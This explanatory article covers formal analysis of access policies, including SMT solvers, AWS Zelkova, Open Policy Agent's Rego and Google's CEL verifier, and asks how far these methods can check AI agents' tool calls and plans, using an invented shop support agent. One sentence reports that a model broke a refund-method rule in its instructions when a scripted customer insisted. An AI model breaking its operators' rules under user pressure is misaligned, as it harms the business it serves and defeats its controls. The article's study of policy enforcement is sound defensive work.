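# Automated reasoning over access policies as a precedent for checking AI agents' plans

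## Access policies, tool calls and plans: the basic terms

Access control determines who may do what in a computer system, such as which employees can open the payroll file and which programs can delete a database. Cloud providers let their customers write these permissions as machine-readable rules. People make mistakes as the rules accumulate and interact, so Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses logic solvers to find out what the rules could ever allow. AI agents are language models that act by calling software tools, and they raise a similar problem. When an agent proposes to refund an order or send an email, software has to decide whether to allow it. The methods that work for cloud permissions are an obvious thing to try here. Whether they fit depends on what an agent's request contains and what it leaves out.

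An *access request* has four parts: a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource (the thing acted on) and a context (circumstances such as the time or the network address). *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) made this form an industry standard, though it calls the principal the "subject" and makes the context optional. In the request "Can Alice view document 123 at 16:30 on Tuesday?", the time is the context. The answer is true or false, sometimes with a reason.

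A *policy* is a set of machine-readable rules that maps each access request to allow or deny. A *written rule* is the sentence in a staff handbook that somebody later turns into a policy. The two can disagree, as an example below shows. Policies usually start from *default deny*, which means the system refuses a request unless some rule allows it. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, formally describes AWS's own policy language. In that language, an allow statement grants access that would otherwise be refused, and a deny statement overrides it, whatever order the statements come in. Default deny makes omissions easier to notice, because a person locked out by a missing allow rule complains, while a missing deny rule under the opposite convention may go unnoticed for years.

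A *tool call* is an agent's request to run a named function with given arguments. In the Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting language models to tools, a call is a short message whose core is just that, a name and some arguments. For a shop's refund tool the core might look like this:

`{"name": "process_refund", "arguments": {"order_id": "1182", "amount": 120}}`

The language model only writes this text. Another program has to run the function, so the call can be checked first. The check can be placed in a *gateway*, a component between the agent and its tools that every call must pass through.

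A *plan* is a set of tool calls, with their order and branches, that an agent proposes before any of them runs. For example, an agent might plan to look up order 1182, refund the price if the parcel never arrived, and then email the customer. Many agents never write a plan and instead choose each call after seeing the result of the last one. Plans usually leave some values blank, such as the refund amount in this example, which is unknown until the lookup returns the price.

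### A shop's support agent

The running example is an online shop whose customer-support agent has three tools: `look_up_order`, `process_refund` and `send_email`. The shop has four written rules.

- Rule 1: no single refund of $500 or more.
- Rule 2: refunds to one customer may not total more than $500 in a day.
- Rule 3: the agent must look up an order before refunding it.
- Rule 4: the agent may not email customer data outside the company.

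The example is invented, but it closely resembles published ones. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* opens with an online retailer's agent that might issue refunds above its limit or look up one customer's data while serving another. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of language models as graders of agents' work, gives its refund agent eight rules. Two of these require the agent to look up the order before judging it and to refund exactly the amount that an eligibility check authorised.

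### One request or every request

To answer a question about a single request, such as "May Alice open this document now?", a program sends the request to a *policy engine* such as Open Policy Agent. The engine applies the rules and returns allow or deny. This is called *evaluation*. Every detail the rules refer to is already known, in this case the user's name, the document and the time.

*Analysis* answers questions about all the requests a policy could allow, such as whether anyone outside the company could ever open a document. Those requests include ones from people who have not signed up yet. Amazon's storage service analyzes the policy on each customer's bucket, a container for files, and labels the bucket public or not public. All Things Distributed's *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning* defines a bucket as public if its policy allows at least one public request, and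 not public if the policy denies all of them. Choosing the right label is hard because the analysis must account for every possible public request.

Testing sample requests can show that an outsider can read the file, but it can't show that no outsider can. Even if an administrator evaluates ten thousand requests from invented outsiders and none is allowed, the next one might come from a network address that an old exception still covers. Testing every possible request is impractical, because a 32-bit internet address alone has more than four billion possible values, and each of those combines with every principal, action and file name. Backes and colleagues report that AWS users who tried to list all possible requests quickly found it intractable. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, which presents a toolkit for Cedar, the company's open-source policy language, likewise warns that test cases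 such as "Can Alice view this document?" catch only the obvious mistakes.

Analysis avoids the listing by treating the request as an unknown, like *x* in algebra. It turns the policy into a formula about that unknown and checks whether any value would produce an unwanted result.

### Solvers, counterexamples and soundness

The program that does the algebra is an *SMT solver*. SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories, where the "theories" are built-in rules for how numbers, strings of text, bit vectors and other kinds of data behave. A user gives the solver some constraints, and it looks for values that meet all of them at once, as *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues, 2025) explains for beginners. If such values exist, the constraints are *satisfiable*, and the solver can print a set of values that works. If none exist, the constraints are *unsatisfiable*.

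AWS's own documentation contains a nice case to practise on. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a sample policy for a refund tool. The written requirement there limits refunds to "$500 or less". The policy tests whether the amount is less than 500. Do the two agree? Leave out everything except the amount, and look for a refund that the requirement permits and the policy refuses:

amount ≤ 500 ∧ ¬(amount < 500)

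(∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".) This formula is satisfiable and has exactly one solution, amount = 500. That solution is a *counterexample*, which is a concrete request or run, found by a solver, that breaks the property being checked. Here the property is that the policy permits everything the requirement permits. A tester who tried $50, $499, $501 and $2,000 would have missed the counterexample, because the policy and the requirement agree on all four amounts.

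Now turn the question round. Could the policy ever permit a refund that the requirement forbids?

amount < 500 ∧ ¬(amount ≤ 500)

No number is both below and above 500, so this is unsatisfiable. The statement "if amount < 500, then amount ≤ 500" is therefore true for every amount, and logicians call such a statement *valid*. Microsoft's *Propositional Logic*, a page of the guide to the solver Z3, gives the general rule that a formula is valid precisely when its negation is unsatisfiable. Policy analysis uses this rule constantly. An analyst can prove that a statement always holds by having the solver search for a case where it fails and establish that there is none.

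So AWS's sample policy errs on the strict side. It never pays out more than the requirement allows, but a customer owed exactly $500 gets nothing. In the vocabulary of the field the requirement is *more permissive* than the policy, since it allows everything the policy allows and something else besides. (The shop's Rule 1 forbids refunds of $500 or more, so for the shop "less than 500" would be exactly right.)

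A solver can also fail to answer. Comparing an unknown amount with a fixed number is easy, but multiplying two unknown whole numbers, such as a quantity and a unit price, is much harder to reason about. Barrett and colleagues note that the general problem for such formulas is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every one of them, so solvers use heuristics that often work but not always. Questions about text can also defeat a solver, even where an algorithm exists in principle. For example, if `*` stands for any run of characters, is there a string that fits `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`? A person can see that there is none, because the first `*` in the second pattern can cover the extra b. Backes and colleagues found that Z3 and CVC4, two leading solvers of the time, both failed on this question. They also found that small changes in how they wrote a problem could turn a quick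 answer into a search that never ended. Practical tools therefore set a time limit. Zelkova, the AWS policy analyser that Backes and colleagues built, returns "unknown" when the solver runs out of time.

A check is *sound* if it never reports that a property holds when it does not. Answering "unknown" instead of guessing keeps a check sound. Many useful checks are unsound. According to Backes and colleagues, some AWS customers wrote scripts that search the text of a policy for suspicious patterns, such as a wildcard that gives everyone access to a file. The shop could write a similar script that searches its policy for `amount < 500` and, if it finds that text, reports that Rule 1 is enforced. If a colleague then adds a rule further down that lets supervisors refund any amount, the script will still find the text and falsely report that Rule 1 is enforced.

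A check that answered "unknown" to everything would be sound but useless, so users also want *completeness*. AWS describes this for its Cedar toolkit as the guarantee that a reported violation corresponds to at least one real scenario, so there are no false alarms. Neither guarantee covers the translation of the written rule into a formula. If someone writes "less than" where the handbook has "or less", the solver's proof will be correct for the formula, but the formula will express a slightly different rule from the handbook's.

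### What a single call can settle

Rule 1 fits this approach well because the refund amount is an argument of the `process_refund` call. A policy engine can compare the amount with 500 on each call, and a solver can prove ahead of time that the policy never allows a larger refund.

The other rules do not fit so neatly. Suppose the agent refunds a customer $300 in the morning and $300 in the afternoon. Each refund satisfies Rule 1, and together they break Rule 2, but nothing in the afternoon's call mentions the morning. Sending both requests to the policy engine in one batch would not help: under the standard by Gazitt and colleagues, the requests in a batch are independent of each other, so each $300 gets its own yes. For Rule 3 the missing fact is whether a lookup of the same order has already happened. Rule 4 is the most awkward. The recipient's address is in the `send_email` call and so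 is the text, but whether that text is customer data depends on where the agent got it. A blunter rule, no email to outside addresses at all, would need only the address. It would also leave the shop with a support agent that cannot write to customers. (Read literally, Rule 4 already stops the agent from emailing customers their own order details, which is probably not what the shop meant. Written rules are like that.)

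Rules 2, 3 and 4 are *history-dependent*, meaning that the verdict on a call depends on earlier calls, on their results, or on where data came from. If two identical calls should get different verdicts because of what happened before them, any checker that is given only the call must sometimes be wrong. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which puts a second language model between an agent and its tools to vet the calls that change something, includes a formal version of this claim.

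Tools do not automatically supply a history of earlier calls, either. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions, and the protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification notes that a server therefore cannot rely on the connection to relate one call to the next. A shopping-cart server, for example, has to return a basket number, which the model must include in later calls.

Even a full record of the conversation may not be enough to check a call. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) gives the example of a retail rule under which a refund must go to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's account. To apply it, a checker has to compare the call with the shop's records for that order, which may not have appeared in any earlier call. (Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model at the time, broke the rule when a scripted customer insisted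 on a refund to PayPal, even though the rule was in its instructions.) Rule 2 may also require records from outside the conversation, since the morning's refund may belong to a different one.

The three rules can still be enforced. The shop could keep a running total for each customer and have the gateway add it to the context of every refund request. A policy engine could then check Rule 2 with a simple sum. But the shop would have to keep that total accurate, and a proof about the policy would not show that it had.

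The timing of a check also affects what it can catch. AWS analyses the policies for its agent gateway when someone writes them and again when someone attaches them to the gateway, and it evaluates each call as the agent makes it. When someone writes a policy, the agent hasn't made any calls yet, so any guarantee has to cover every possible call. When the agent makes a call, the earlier calls are known, but some of the damage may already be done. For example, the agent may have sent the email before the refund is checked. If the agent proposes a plan first, a checker can examine several intended calls together before any of them runs, though some of their values may still be blank. Which of the shop's four rules can the methods that work for cloud permissions check, and can they do so when someone writes the policy, when the agent proposes its plan, or only when it makes each call?

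## Open Policy Agent: deciding one request or one proposed change

The quickest way for the shop to enforce Rule 1 is to program the refund tool to stop any refund of $500 or more. But if the staff website and the accounting system also contain the limit, somebody has to find and change all three copies when the shop raises it to $600, and an auditor has to read three programs to learn the current limit.

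*Policy as code* is the practice of moving such rules out of applications and into separate files. Engineers keep the files under version control, which records who changed each line and when, and they review, test and deploy each change as they would any other software. The applications then query a policy engine for a decision and enforce it. The Open Policy Agent project, which develops the engine of the same name, describes this as separating decision-making from enforcement. The policy has no effect if an application doesn't query the engine or doesn't enforce its decision. With an agent, the gateway has to query the engine.

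### Where the engine came from

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source policy engine created by engineers at Styra. Its first commit dates from December 28, 2015, according to *Project Insights* from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source projects for cloud computing. CNCF accepted OPA in 2018 and promoted it to "graduated", its highest level, in February 2021. CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces Open Policy Agent Graduation* (2021) lists Google, Microsoft, VMware and Styra as the maintainers' employers at the time. In August 2025, OPA's creators and many of their Styra colleagues moved to Apple, which uses OPA to control access to its own cloud services. According to the project, the governance, licence and list of maintainers would stay the same, though some maintainers now had a different employer.

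A March 2024 post on the project's blog said "thousands of organizations" use OPA (Open Policy Agent, 2025), though nobody can count them exactly because anyone can download the software. heise online's *Apple acquires developer of the Open Policy Agent* lists Netflix and Goldman Sachs as users. CNCF now counts 3,378 contributors from 882 organisations. The project reported just over 450 developers when it released version 1.0 in December 2024, so CNCF presumably counts more than code contributions. Microsoft's *regorus 0.9.1* is a separate interpreter for OPA's policy language, so the language no longer depends on one engine.

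### One refund, step by step

That language is Rego. Here is Rule 1 written in it:

```
package shop.refunds

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.name == "process_refund"
    input.arguments.amount < data.limits.single_refund
}
```

The `default` line implements default deny, and the block below it makes `allow` true if both of its lines hold. `input` is whatever the caller sends with this request, and `data` is information OPA already stores. If the stored data contains `{"limits": {"single_refund": 500}}`, the shop can change the limit there without changing the rule.

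The agent proposes a refund of $450. The gateway sends OPA a web request, addressed to `/v1/data/shop/refunds/allow`, with this content:

`{"input": {"name": "process_refund", "arguments": {"order_id": "1182", "amount": 450}}}`

OPA finds the `allow` rule and checks its two lines. The name matches, and the amount, 450, is less than the stored limit of 500. OPA returns `{"result": true}` and the gateway runs the refund. If the amount is $600, the second line fails. No other rule makes `allow` true, so the default applies and OPA returns `{"result": false}`. Open Policy Agent's *How Does OPA Work* describes a similar exchange for a user who wants to read a server's record. Its input has different fields, a method and a path, which works because OPA accepts any structured data. This is convenient for agents because the tool call goes in almost exactly as the model wrote it.

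A Rego expression can be *undefined* as well as true or false. According to Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language*, any expression that refers to a missing value is undefined, including a "not equal to" comparison. If the amount is missing, this does no harm under the rule above, because `allow` never becomes true and the refund fails. But suppose the shop had written a prohibition instead.

```
deny if {
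    input.name == "process_refund"
    input.arguments.amount >= 500
}
```

Suppose a developer renames the tool's `amount` field to `refund_amount`. The second line is now undefined for every refund, so `deny` is never true, and a gateway that blocks only on `deny` will pay out a refund of any size. *RegoMender* (2026), which uses language models to repair faulty Rego, opens with a realistic example of this failure. A rule for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, is supposed to reject certain workloads based on their labels, but it doesn't deny a workload that has no labels field.

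An error message can also stop a `deny` rule from denying a request. In one of the documentation's examples, the rule uses the function `sprintf` to put the user's name into its message. If the name is missing, the rule produces nothing, although the name has no bearing on whether the request is acceptable. Rego's newer way of building messages prints `<undefined>` in place of the missing name, and the rule still denies the request.

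### Rego's descent from Datalog

Rego's designers took their inspiration from Datalog, a decades-old query language in which a program consists of facts and rules and the engine works out what follows from them. The author states what must be true and leaves the order of the steps to the engine. In Rego, "and" joins the lines inside a rule, while "or" joins several rules with the same name. The shop could therefore let supervisors refund any amount by adding a second `allow` rule anywhere in the same package:

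```
allow if {
    input.name == "process_refund"
    some person in data.supervisors
    person.id == input.user
}
```

This addition would have made the text-searching script in the previous section give the wrong answer. OPA is less prone to that error because it evaluates every `allow` rule each time. Here `person` is a variable, so OPA also has to do a small search through the stored list of supervisors for an entry that makes all the lines true.

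This is not the kind of search an SMT solver makes, because OPA has already received the request and only looks through stored data.

Rego extends Datalog to nested documents, such as a list of sites that each contain a list of servers, and has many built-in functions for tasks such as adding numbers and handling text. Snyk, a security company, notes that Rego prevents some forms of recursion (rules defined in terms of themselves) to help ensure that evaluation finishes. This is useful when a customer is waiting for a gateway's decision, but it does not necessarily make questions about all possible inputs easy to answer.

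### Fixing what is known and keeping the rest

OPA can also evaluate a request with some values missing. In *partial evaluation*, the caller marks these values as unknown. OPA evaluates everything that does not depend on them and returns the remaining conditions.

Take the plan from the previous section, in which the agent will look up order 1182 and then refund its price. Before the lookup, the gateway knows which tool the agent intends to call and that the agent is not on the list of supervisors, but it doesn't know the amount. It marks `input.arguments.amount` as unknown. OPA finds that the tool's name matches, so that line drops out. The supervisor rule fails, so it drops out too. OPA fetches the limit from the stored data, and one condition is left:

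`input.arguments.amount < 500`

The gateway can keep this and test it as soon as the lookup returns a price.

OPA's developers introduced partial evaluation for speed. Open Policy Agent's *Partial Evaluation* reports timings for a role-based policy with 2,000 roles and 2,000 assignments of users to roles. Ordinary evaluation took about 45 milliseconds per request. After partial evaluation had turned the roles into simple rules that OPA could look up directly, a request took about 0.06 milliseconds. The preparation took 32 seconds, and OPA has to repeat it whenever the roles change. The conditions that remain after partial evaluation are also useful outside OPA. Julia Computing's *API Reference*, which documents a programming interface to OPA, mentions translating them into SQL database queries. A database can then return only the rows that a user may see.

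This is closer to analysis than ordinary evaluation is, because the condition `amount < 500` covers every possible amount at once. But OPA does not solve the conditions it returns. In another example in the documentation, a rule computes a risk score of ten points per deletion plus one per addition and requires the total to be below 100. If the numbers of deletions and additions are unknown, OPA saves the comparison for later. If the shop mistakenly wrote a rule requiring an amount both below 500 and above 600, OPA would save those two comparisons in the same way, whereas a solver would report that no amount can meet both.

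### Scoring a Terraform plan

So far OPA has decided one call at a time, but its input can be any structured data, including a list of changes that nobody has made yet. The best-established example comes from Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for managing cloud infrastructure. An engineer writes down which servers, networks and databases should exist. Terraform compares this description with what does exist, calculates the changes needed and writes them out as a plan. The engineer can inspect the plan, and OPA can check it against policies, before the engineer tells Terraform to apply it.

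Open Policy Agent's *Terraform* is a tutorial that gives each kind of change a weight:

| Resource | Create | Modify | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-scaling group | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| Single server | 1 | 1 | 10 |

An auto-scaling group is a set of servers that grows and shrinks with demand, so deleting the group can take down a whole service. The policy adds up the weights of all the changes in the plan. It approves the plan if the total is below 30 and the plan makes no changes to IAM, the AWS system that controls permissions.

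The tutorial's first plan creates one group, one server and a template for the group's servers. The group adds 10 to the score, the server adds 1 and the template adds nothing, so the total is 11 and OPA approves the plan. The second plan creates three groups and one server, for a score of 3 × 10 + 1 = 31, and OPA rejects it.

No single change in the second plan scores more than 10. If OPA had looked at the changes one by one, with the same threshold, it would have approved all of them. The shop's Rule 2 has the same structure. If an agent's plan listed two $300 refunds, a Rego rule could add them up just as easily. (Refunds from earlier in the day would have to come from stored data. The tutorial suggests something similar for Terraform, where OPA can receive the identity of the user and the current state of the infrastructure along with the plan.)

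The tutorial's policy, which is only a teaching example, also has two gaps. Its score counts only the two resource types in the table, so a plan that deletes every database scores zero. Its IAM test matches only resources whose type is exactly `aws_iam`, but the types Terraform uses have longer names, such as `aws_iam_role`, so a plan that creates a new administrator role would pass.

HashiCorp's hosted service, HCP Terraform, has built-in OPA checks. It combines the plan with details of the run and passes both to OPA. HashiCorp suggests rules such as keeping production systems in the correct region or forbidding new deployments on Fridays. OPA returns a list, usually of violations, and HashiCorp documents that an empty list counts as a pass. If a rule contains a misspelled field name, Rego treats the field as undefined and the rule finds no violations, so the result looks the same as it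 would for a plan with none.

### What Terraform supplies and an agent may not

Terraform makes this kind of check possible by first producing a plan that lists every change it will make. Each entry gives the resource's type, the action, and the resource's settings before and after, always in the same format. Terraform is also deterministic, so the same description and starting state produce the same plan. The program that calculates the plan also carries it out later.

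A language model that writes an infrastructure description may well specify something foolish, but if the tool is Terraform, ordinary software still works out what the description would change, and OPA checks the result. *How to Govern AI-Generated Infrastructure with Policy as Code and OPA* (Adeniyi, 2026) recommends policy checks for infrastructure descriptions written by AI.

A Terraform plan marks some values as unknown because they are settled only when the cloud provider creates the resource. For the server in the tutorial, these include its subnet, its firewall groups and whether it will have a public internet address. A company rule against servers with public addresses therefore can't be decided from that plan. A policy can check the list of unknowns and send the plan to a person. If it instead denies only plans where the address setting is true, it will find no such setting among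 the planned values and let this plan through, even though the server might get a public address.

An agent's plan may lack much more than a Terraform plan does. A language model writes it as a forecast of what the agent will do, and the forecast can leave out a step. The agent may also depart from the plan after the first tool result, unless the gateway enforces it. A Terraform plan may lack a server's address, but it still shows that there will be a server. A support agent's plan may have to leave open whether the agent will issue a refund or send an apology until it has read the order. A tool call also has no "before" and "after" values. The `send_email` call gives a recipient and a text, and any other information about its effects has to come from another source.

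### Deciding an input and proving a policy

OPA gave the right answers for $450 and $600. What about a refund of minus $50? Since −50 is less than 500, OPA allows it, and depending on how the payment system reads a negative refund, the shop might end up charging the customer. A solver could find the case from the question "does the policy allow any refund that is not a positive amount?", which for this policy comes down to

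amount < 500 ∧ amount ≤ 0

This is satisfiable, and −50 is one of many counterexamples. OPA cannot check satisfiability, because it evaluates only the input it is given and proves nothing about other inputs.

People who write Rego therefore rely on tests, and so do researchers who have language models write it. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) turns written rules into Rego and counts a policy as correct if it compiles, satisfies a style checker, and passes both the tests that expect an allow and those that expect a deny. *RegoMender* comes with 1,159 Rego repair cases and validates its repairs with OPA's checking and testing commands. Neither procedure would detect the minus $50 refund unless one of the tests included it.

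OPA's community noticed the gap early. A discussion that began in June 2019 led to *Formal Verification for Policy Configurations*, a set of notes from TAG Security, CNCF's security advisory group. The notes call for a tool, modeled on Amazon's Zelkova, that could determine whether any user can deploy to a given namespace (a partition of a Kubernetes system) or whether one policy is more permissive than another. They list Rego among the possible languages for it. One of the options they give readers for the time being is to write up the problem and hope that more capable people take it up.

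As of late 2026, there seems to be no published translation of Rego into solver formulas, although some company may well have a private one. A policy as small as Rule 1 is easy to translate by hand. The full language is another matter. CNCF TAG Security lists loops and arrays of changing size among the open difficulties, and Rego policies are full of both. The built-in functions are a further obstacle, because a solver needs an account of what each one does. A version of OPA for Apple's Swift language started with more than 80 of them, and that was only part of the full set. Undefined values add a third outcome to every comparison. (The designers of Cedar, AWS's policy language, avoided much of this by leaving hard-to-analyse features out.)

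Even with a complete translation, the shop could not use a proof about a Rego policy to rule out bugs in OPA itself. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) points out that nobody has verified the engine that runs the rules, so OPA's users have to trust it.

Google has done the job for a neighbouring language. Its Common Expression Language (CEL) also serves for writing policies, including rules about what may run on Kubernetes, and Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) presents a verifier for it that uses the solver Z3. In one example, a policy allows ports 80 and 443 (the numbered channels for web traffic) in production only. An AI agent tidies the expression and loses a pair of brackets:

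`is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443`

CEL applies "and" before "or", so the new version allows port 443 everywhere. The verifier compares the two versions over all inputs and returns port 443 outside production as the counterexample.

The verifier returns "inconclusive" when an apparent violation depends on a custom function for which it has no formula, but Google promises that every violation it reports is real. It searches nested lists only to a depth the user sets, so a clean result presumably holds only to that depth. A verifier for Rego would face both problems more often, and might often return "inconclusive" because Rego has many built-in functions.

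## Zelkova: answering questions about every possible request

Researchers were checking policies against all possible requests more than a decade before Amazon published its own method. In *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies*, Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues (2005) presented Margrave, an analyser for an industry-standard policy language called XACML. The paper's main example is a university's policy on grades, whose first draft lets students receive final grades and faculty assign them. Margrave found that a student could also assign a grade by asking to receive one and to assign one in the same request. XACML lets a request name several actions, and the draft permitted the entire request because it permitted one of them. After the team ruled out such requests, Margrave found that a student who was also a faculty member could still assign grades.

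Margrave can also compare two versions of a policy without a written property to check. This is useful because few organisations have a list of formal properties, but they all have a previous version of their policy. In one example, a careless edit gave teaching assistants the same rights as faculty. The comparison listed eight kinds of request that the new version permitted and the old one didn't. Four involved final grades, which the edit should not have affected.

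Margrave stores a policy as a decision diagram, a flowchart of yes/no questions (is the requester a student? is the action "assign"?) with the repeated parts merged. The policy of Continue, a real program for managing academic conferences, needed 50 such questions. Margrave built the diagram in about two seconds, and each property check after that was too fast to measure in milliseconds. Each question has to be about a specific value in the policy, such as a role, so Margrave could not handle a condition like "under 18".

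*Automated Verification of Access Control Policies Using a SAT Solver* (Hughes and Bultan, 2008) handled more of XACML. A SAT solver is simpler than an SMT solver in that all its variables are either true or false. In the paper's example, people may vote if they are at least 18 and have not voted yet, and a later addition lets people look up the results. The solver found a single request in which a 17-year-old who has already voted asks both to vote and to see the results. The combined policy permits this request, so the 17-year-old can vote any number of times.

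Hughes and Bultan had to limit how many values each field could take so they could represent text with true-or-false variables. They explain the risk with the same example. If the analysis covers only strings of fewer than six characters, the solver can test the action `vote` but not `getresult`, so it never constructs the request that exposes the flaw and reports no violation. Backes and colleagues call the method unsound for this reason, although it is sound up to the chosen limit. The method can also raise false alarms. It treats "under 18" and "under 21" as unrelated variables, so the solver may generate a case where somebody is under 18 but not under 21. Hughes and Bultan saw no false alarms in their experiments. SMT solvers avoid both problems because they have built-in rules for numbers and for strings of any length.

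### From a policy to a formula

Zelkova translates policies in AWS's own language into formulas for SMT solvers. A policy in that language is a list of statements. Each statement has an effect (allow or deny), some principals, some actions, some resources and, optionally, some conditions. Backes and colleagues turn the whole list into one formula, which is true of exactly those requests that the policy allows:

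(A₁ ∨ A₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(D₁ ∨ D₂ ∨ …)

Here ∨ means "or", A₁, A₂ and so on are the allow statements, and D₁, D₂ and so on are the deny statements. To be allowed, a request has to match at least one allow statement and no deny statement. If it matches no allow statement, the left half of the formula is false, so the whole formula is false and the request is denied by default.

Each statement is a smaller formula about the request's principal *p*, action *a* and resource *r*:

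(p = p₁ ∨ p = p₂ ∨ …) ∧ (a = a₁ ∨ a = a₂ ∨ …) ∧ (r = r₁ ∨ r = r₂ ∨ …) ∧ C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ …

The request must match one of the listed principals, one of the actions and one of the resources, and meet every condition C₁, C₂ and so on.

### The exam and the answers

Backes and colleagues illustrate the encoding with a university course, CS240, that keeps its exam and the answers in a bucket. Policy X has two statements:

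- Allow students to read `cs240/Exam.pdf`.
- Allow teaching assistants to read `cs240/Exam.pdf` and `cs240/Answer.pdf`.

Policy Y also has two:

- Allow everyone to read `cs240/*`, meaning any file in the folder.
- Deny students permission to read `cs240/Answer.pdf`.

All four statements are about the same action, reading a file, so the action can drop out of the formulas. With short names for the people and the two files, the policies become:

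```
X:  (p = students ∧ r = exam)
    ∨ (p = assistants ∧ (r = exam ∨ r = answers))

Y:  r matches "cs240/*"
    ∧ ¬(p = students ∧ r = answers)
```

The first line of Y doesn't mention *p* because that statement applies to everyone.

Does Y allow everything that X allows? In logical terms, is X ⇒ Y valid, where ⇒ means "if … then"? The solver looks for a request that makes X true and Y false:

X ∧ ¬Y

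This example is small enough to check by hand. Y denies a read request only if the file is outside `cs240/` or a student is asking for the answers. X mentions only files inside `cs240/`, and the only file it lets students read is the exam. So Y never denies a request that X allows. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable, and X ⇒ Y holds for every request.

In the other direction, the solver looks for a request that Y allows and X refuses, and many exist. A student can read `cs240/Class-Roster.pdf`, if that file exists. Much worse, a stranger can read `cs240/Answer.pdf`, because the deny statement applies only to students. A student can therefore get the answers by not signing in as a student. Policy Y makes the whole folder public, even though it looks like a tidier version of policy X that still protects the answers.

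Zelkova compares two policies and returns one of four results: less permissive, more permissive, equivalent, or incomparable, meaning each policy allows some requests that the other refuses. In 2018, the solver could produce a request that explained the result, but Zelkova didn't show it to the user. Backes and colleagues listed showing it as future work.

The result also doesn't show how much more permissive a policy is. Giving one student access to one extra file and giving everyone access to a whole folder both count as "more permissive". *CloudSec* (2023) describes a policy analyser whose developers could not build on Zelkova because it is not open source. For measuring the difference between two policies, the paper points to a tool called Quacky, which uses solvers that count solutions.

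### Wildcards, network addresses and missing values

The formula for policy Y contains "matches `cs240/*`", which Zelkova has to translate into a form a solver can use. If a pattern contains one or two `*` wildcards, Zelkova translates it into simple constraints on how the text begins, what it contains and how it ends. For example, `cs2*/Exam*` becomes "starts with `cs2` and contains `/Exam`".

Such constraints can be slightly too loose. For example, the pattern `ab*bc` becomes "starts with `ab` and ends with `bc`". The string `abc` meets both constraints because its single `b` counts twice, but it doesn't fit the pattern, so Zelkova adds a constraint that the string is not `abc`. With three or more `*` wildcards, the order of the pieces also matters. The string `acbd` starts with `a`, contains `b` and `c`, and ends with `d`, but it doesn't fit `a*b*c*d` because its `c` comes before its `b`.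 For these patterns, and for any pattern with the `?` wildcard (exactly one character), Zelkova uses *regular expressions*, a standard notation for text patterns that keeps the pieces in order.

Some AWS policy conditions ignore case and others don't. If a policy applies both kinds to the same value, Zelkova turns the case-insensitive string into a regular expression that allows either case for each letter, so `Uploads` becomes `[uU][pP][lL][oO][aA][dD][sS]`.

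Network addresses need a different treatment. The range 11.22.33.0/24 means all the addresses whose first 24 bits are the same as those of 11.22.33.0, which are the addresses from 11.22.33.0 to 11.22.33.255. Zelkova represents the unknown address as a vector of 32 bits, sets the last eight to zero and compares the result with the start of the range:

(address & 255.255.255.0) = 11.22.33.0

Here & keeps a bit of the address wherever the other number has a 1 and replaces it with 0 elsewhere. The wider range 11.22.0.0/16 becomes

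(address & 255.255.0.0) = 11.22.0.0

A solver can prove that every address satisfying the /24 formula also satisfies the /16 formula, so a policy that narrows its range from /16 to /24 can only become stricter. The converse is false, because 11.22.34.1 satisfies the /16 formula but not the /24 formula.

A request may also lack a value that a condition refers to. AWS calls the names of such values *condition keys*. The key `aws:sourceVpc`, for instance, identifies the private network that a request came from, and a request from the open internet has no such value. Zelkova gives each key a companion variable that records whether the request includes it. A condition that the source network must be `vpc-111bbb222` becomes

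vpcExists ∧ vpc = "vpc-111bbb222"

so a request without the key fails. AWS also has a version of the condition with the suffix `IfExists`, which becomes

vpcExists ⇒ vpc = "vpc-111bbb222"

An "if … then" formula is true whenever its "if" part is false, so a request without the key passes.

According to AWS's current documentation, *IAM JSON policy elements*, a negated condition such as `StringNotLike` is true when the key is missing, a detail that the general formula in the 2018 paper does not show. In Rego, a "not equal to" comparison with a missing value is undefined, so copying such a rule from one language into the other could change its meaning.

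### Writing the property as a policy

Comparing two policies is a good way to review an edit. But an administrator may want to know whether a policy is safe, for example whether anybody can read the computer science department's files from outside the university. In Zelkova, the administrator writes this property as a policy too, which Backes and colleagues call a *boundary policy*. Hughes and Bultan had already written properties as policies for XACML.

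Suppose `vpc-111bbb222` is the university's private network. The boundary policy has two statements:

- Allow everyone to read any file, if the request comes from `vpc-111bbb222`.
- Allow everyone to perform every action other than reading.

The administrator uses this policy only for comparison. It allows every request that the property doesn't forbid, so attaching it to a real bucket would be reckless. Without the statement about other actions, a policy that lets a lecturer upload a file would fail the check, even though the property has nothing to do with uploads.

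If B is the boundary policy, Zelkova checks whether

policy ⇒ B

is valid. A counterexample would have to be a request that B refuses, and B refuses only one kind of request, an attempt to read a file from outside the university's network. Policy Y fails, because it lets a stranger at home read the exam. Policy X fails too. It has no condition on the network, so students can read the exam from home. Whether that matters is for the university to decide.

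Checking whether a policy is safe now means checking that it is no more permissive than another policy, which Zelkova can already do. Boundary policies can also set a minimum. If B allows only what must always work, such as teaching assistants reading the answers, the administrator checks B ⇒ policy instead. Amazon GuardDuty, which detects attacks, uses Zelkova to check that a new customer's policy gives GuardDuty the permissions it needs.

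The shop could write a boundary for Rule 1 that allows refunds only above $0 and below $500, and allows every tool call that isn't a refund. If somebody translated the shop's first Rego rule into a formula, a solver could compare it with this boundary and would find the refund of minus $50 that OPA allowed.

Administrators already know the policy language, so they don't need to learn a second notation. But they can make the same mistakes in a boundary policy as in any other policy. If the administrator typed the wrong network's identifier, Zelkova would correctly prove that only the wrong network could read the files.

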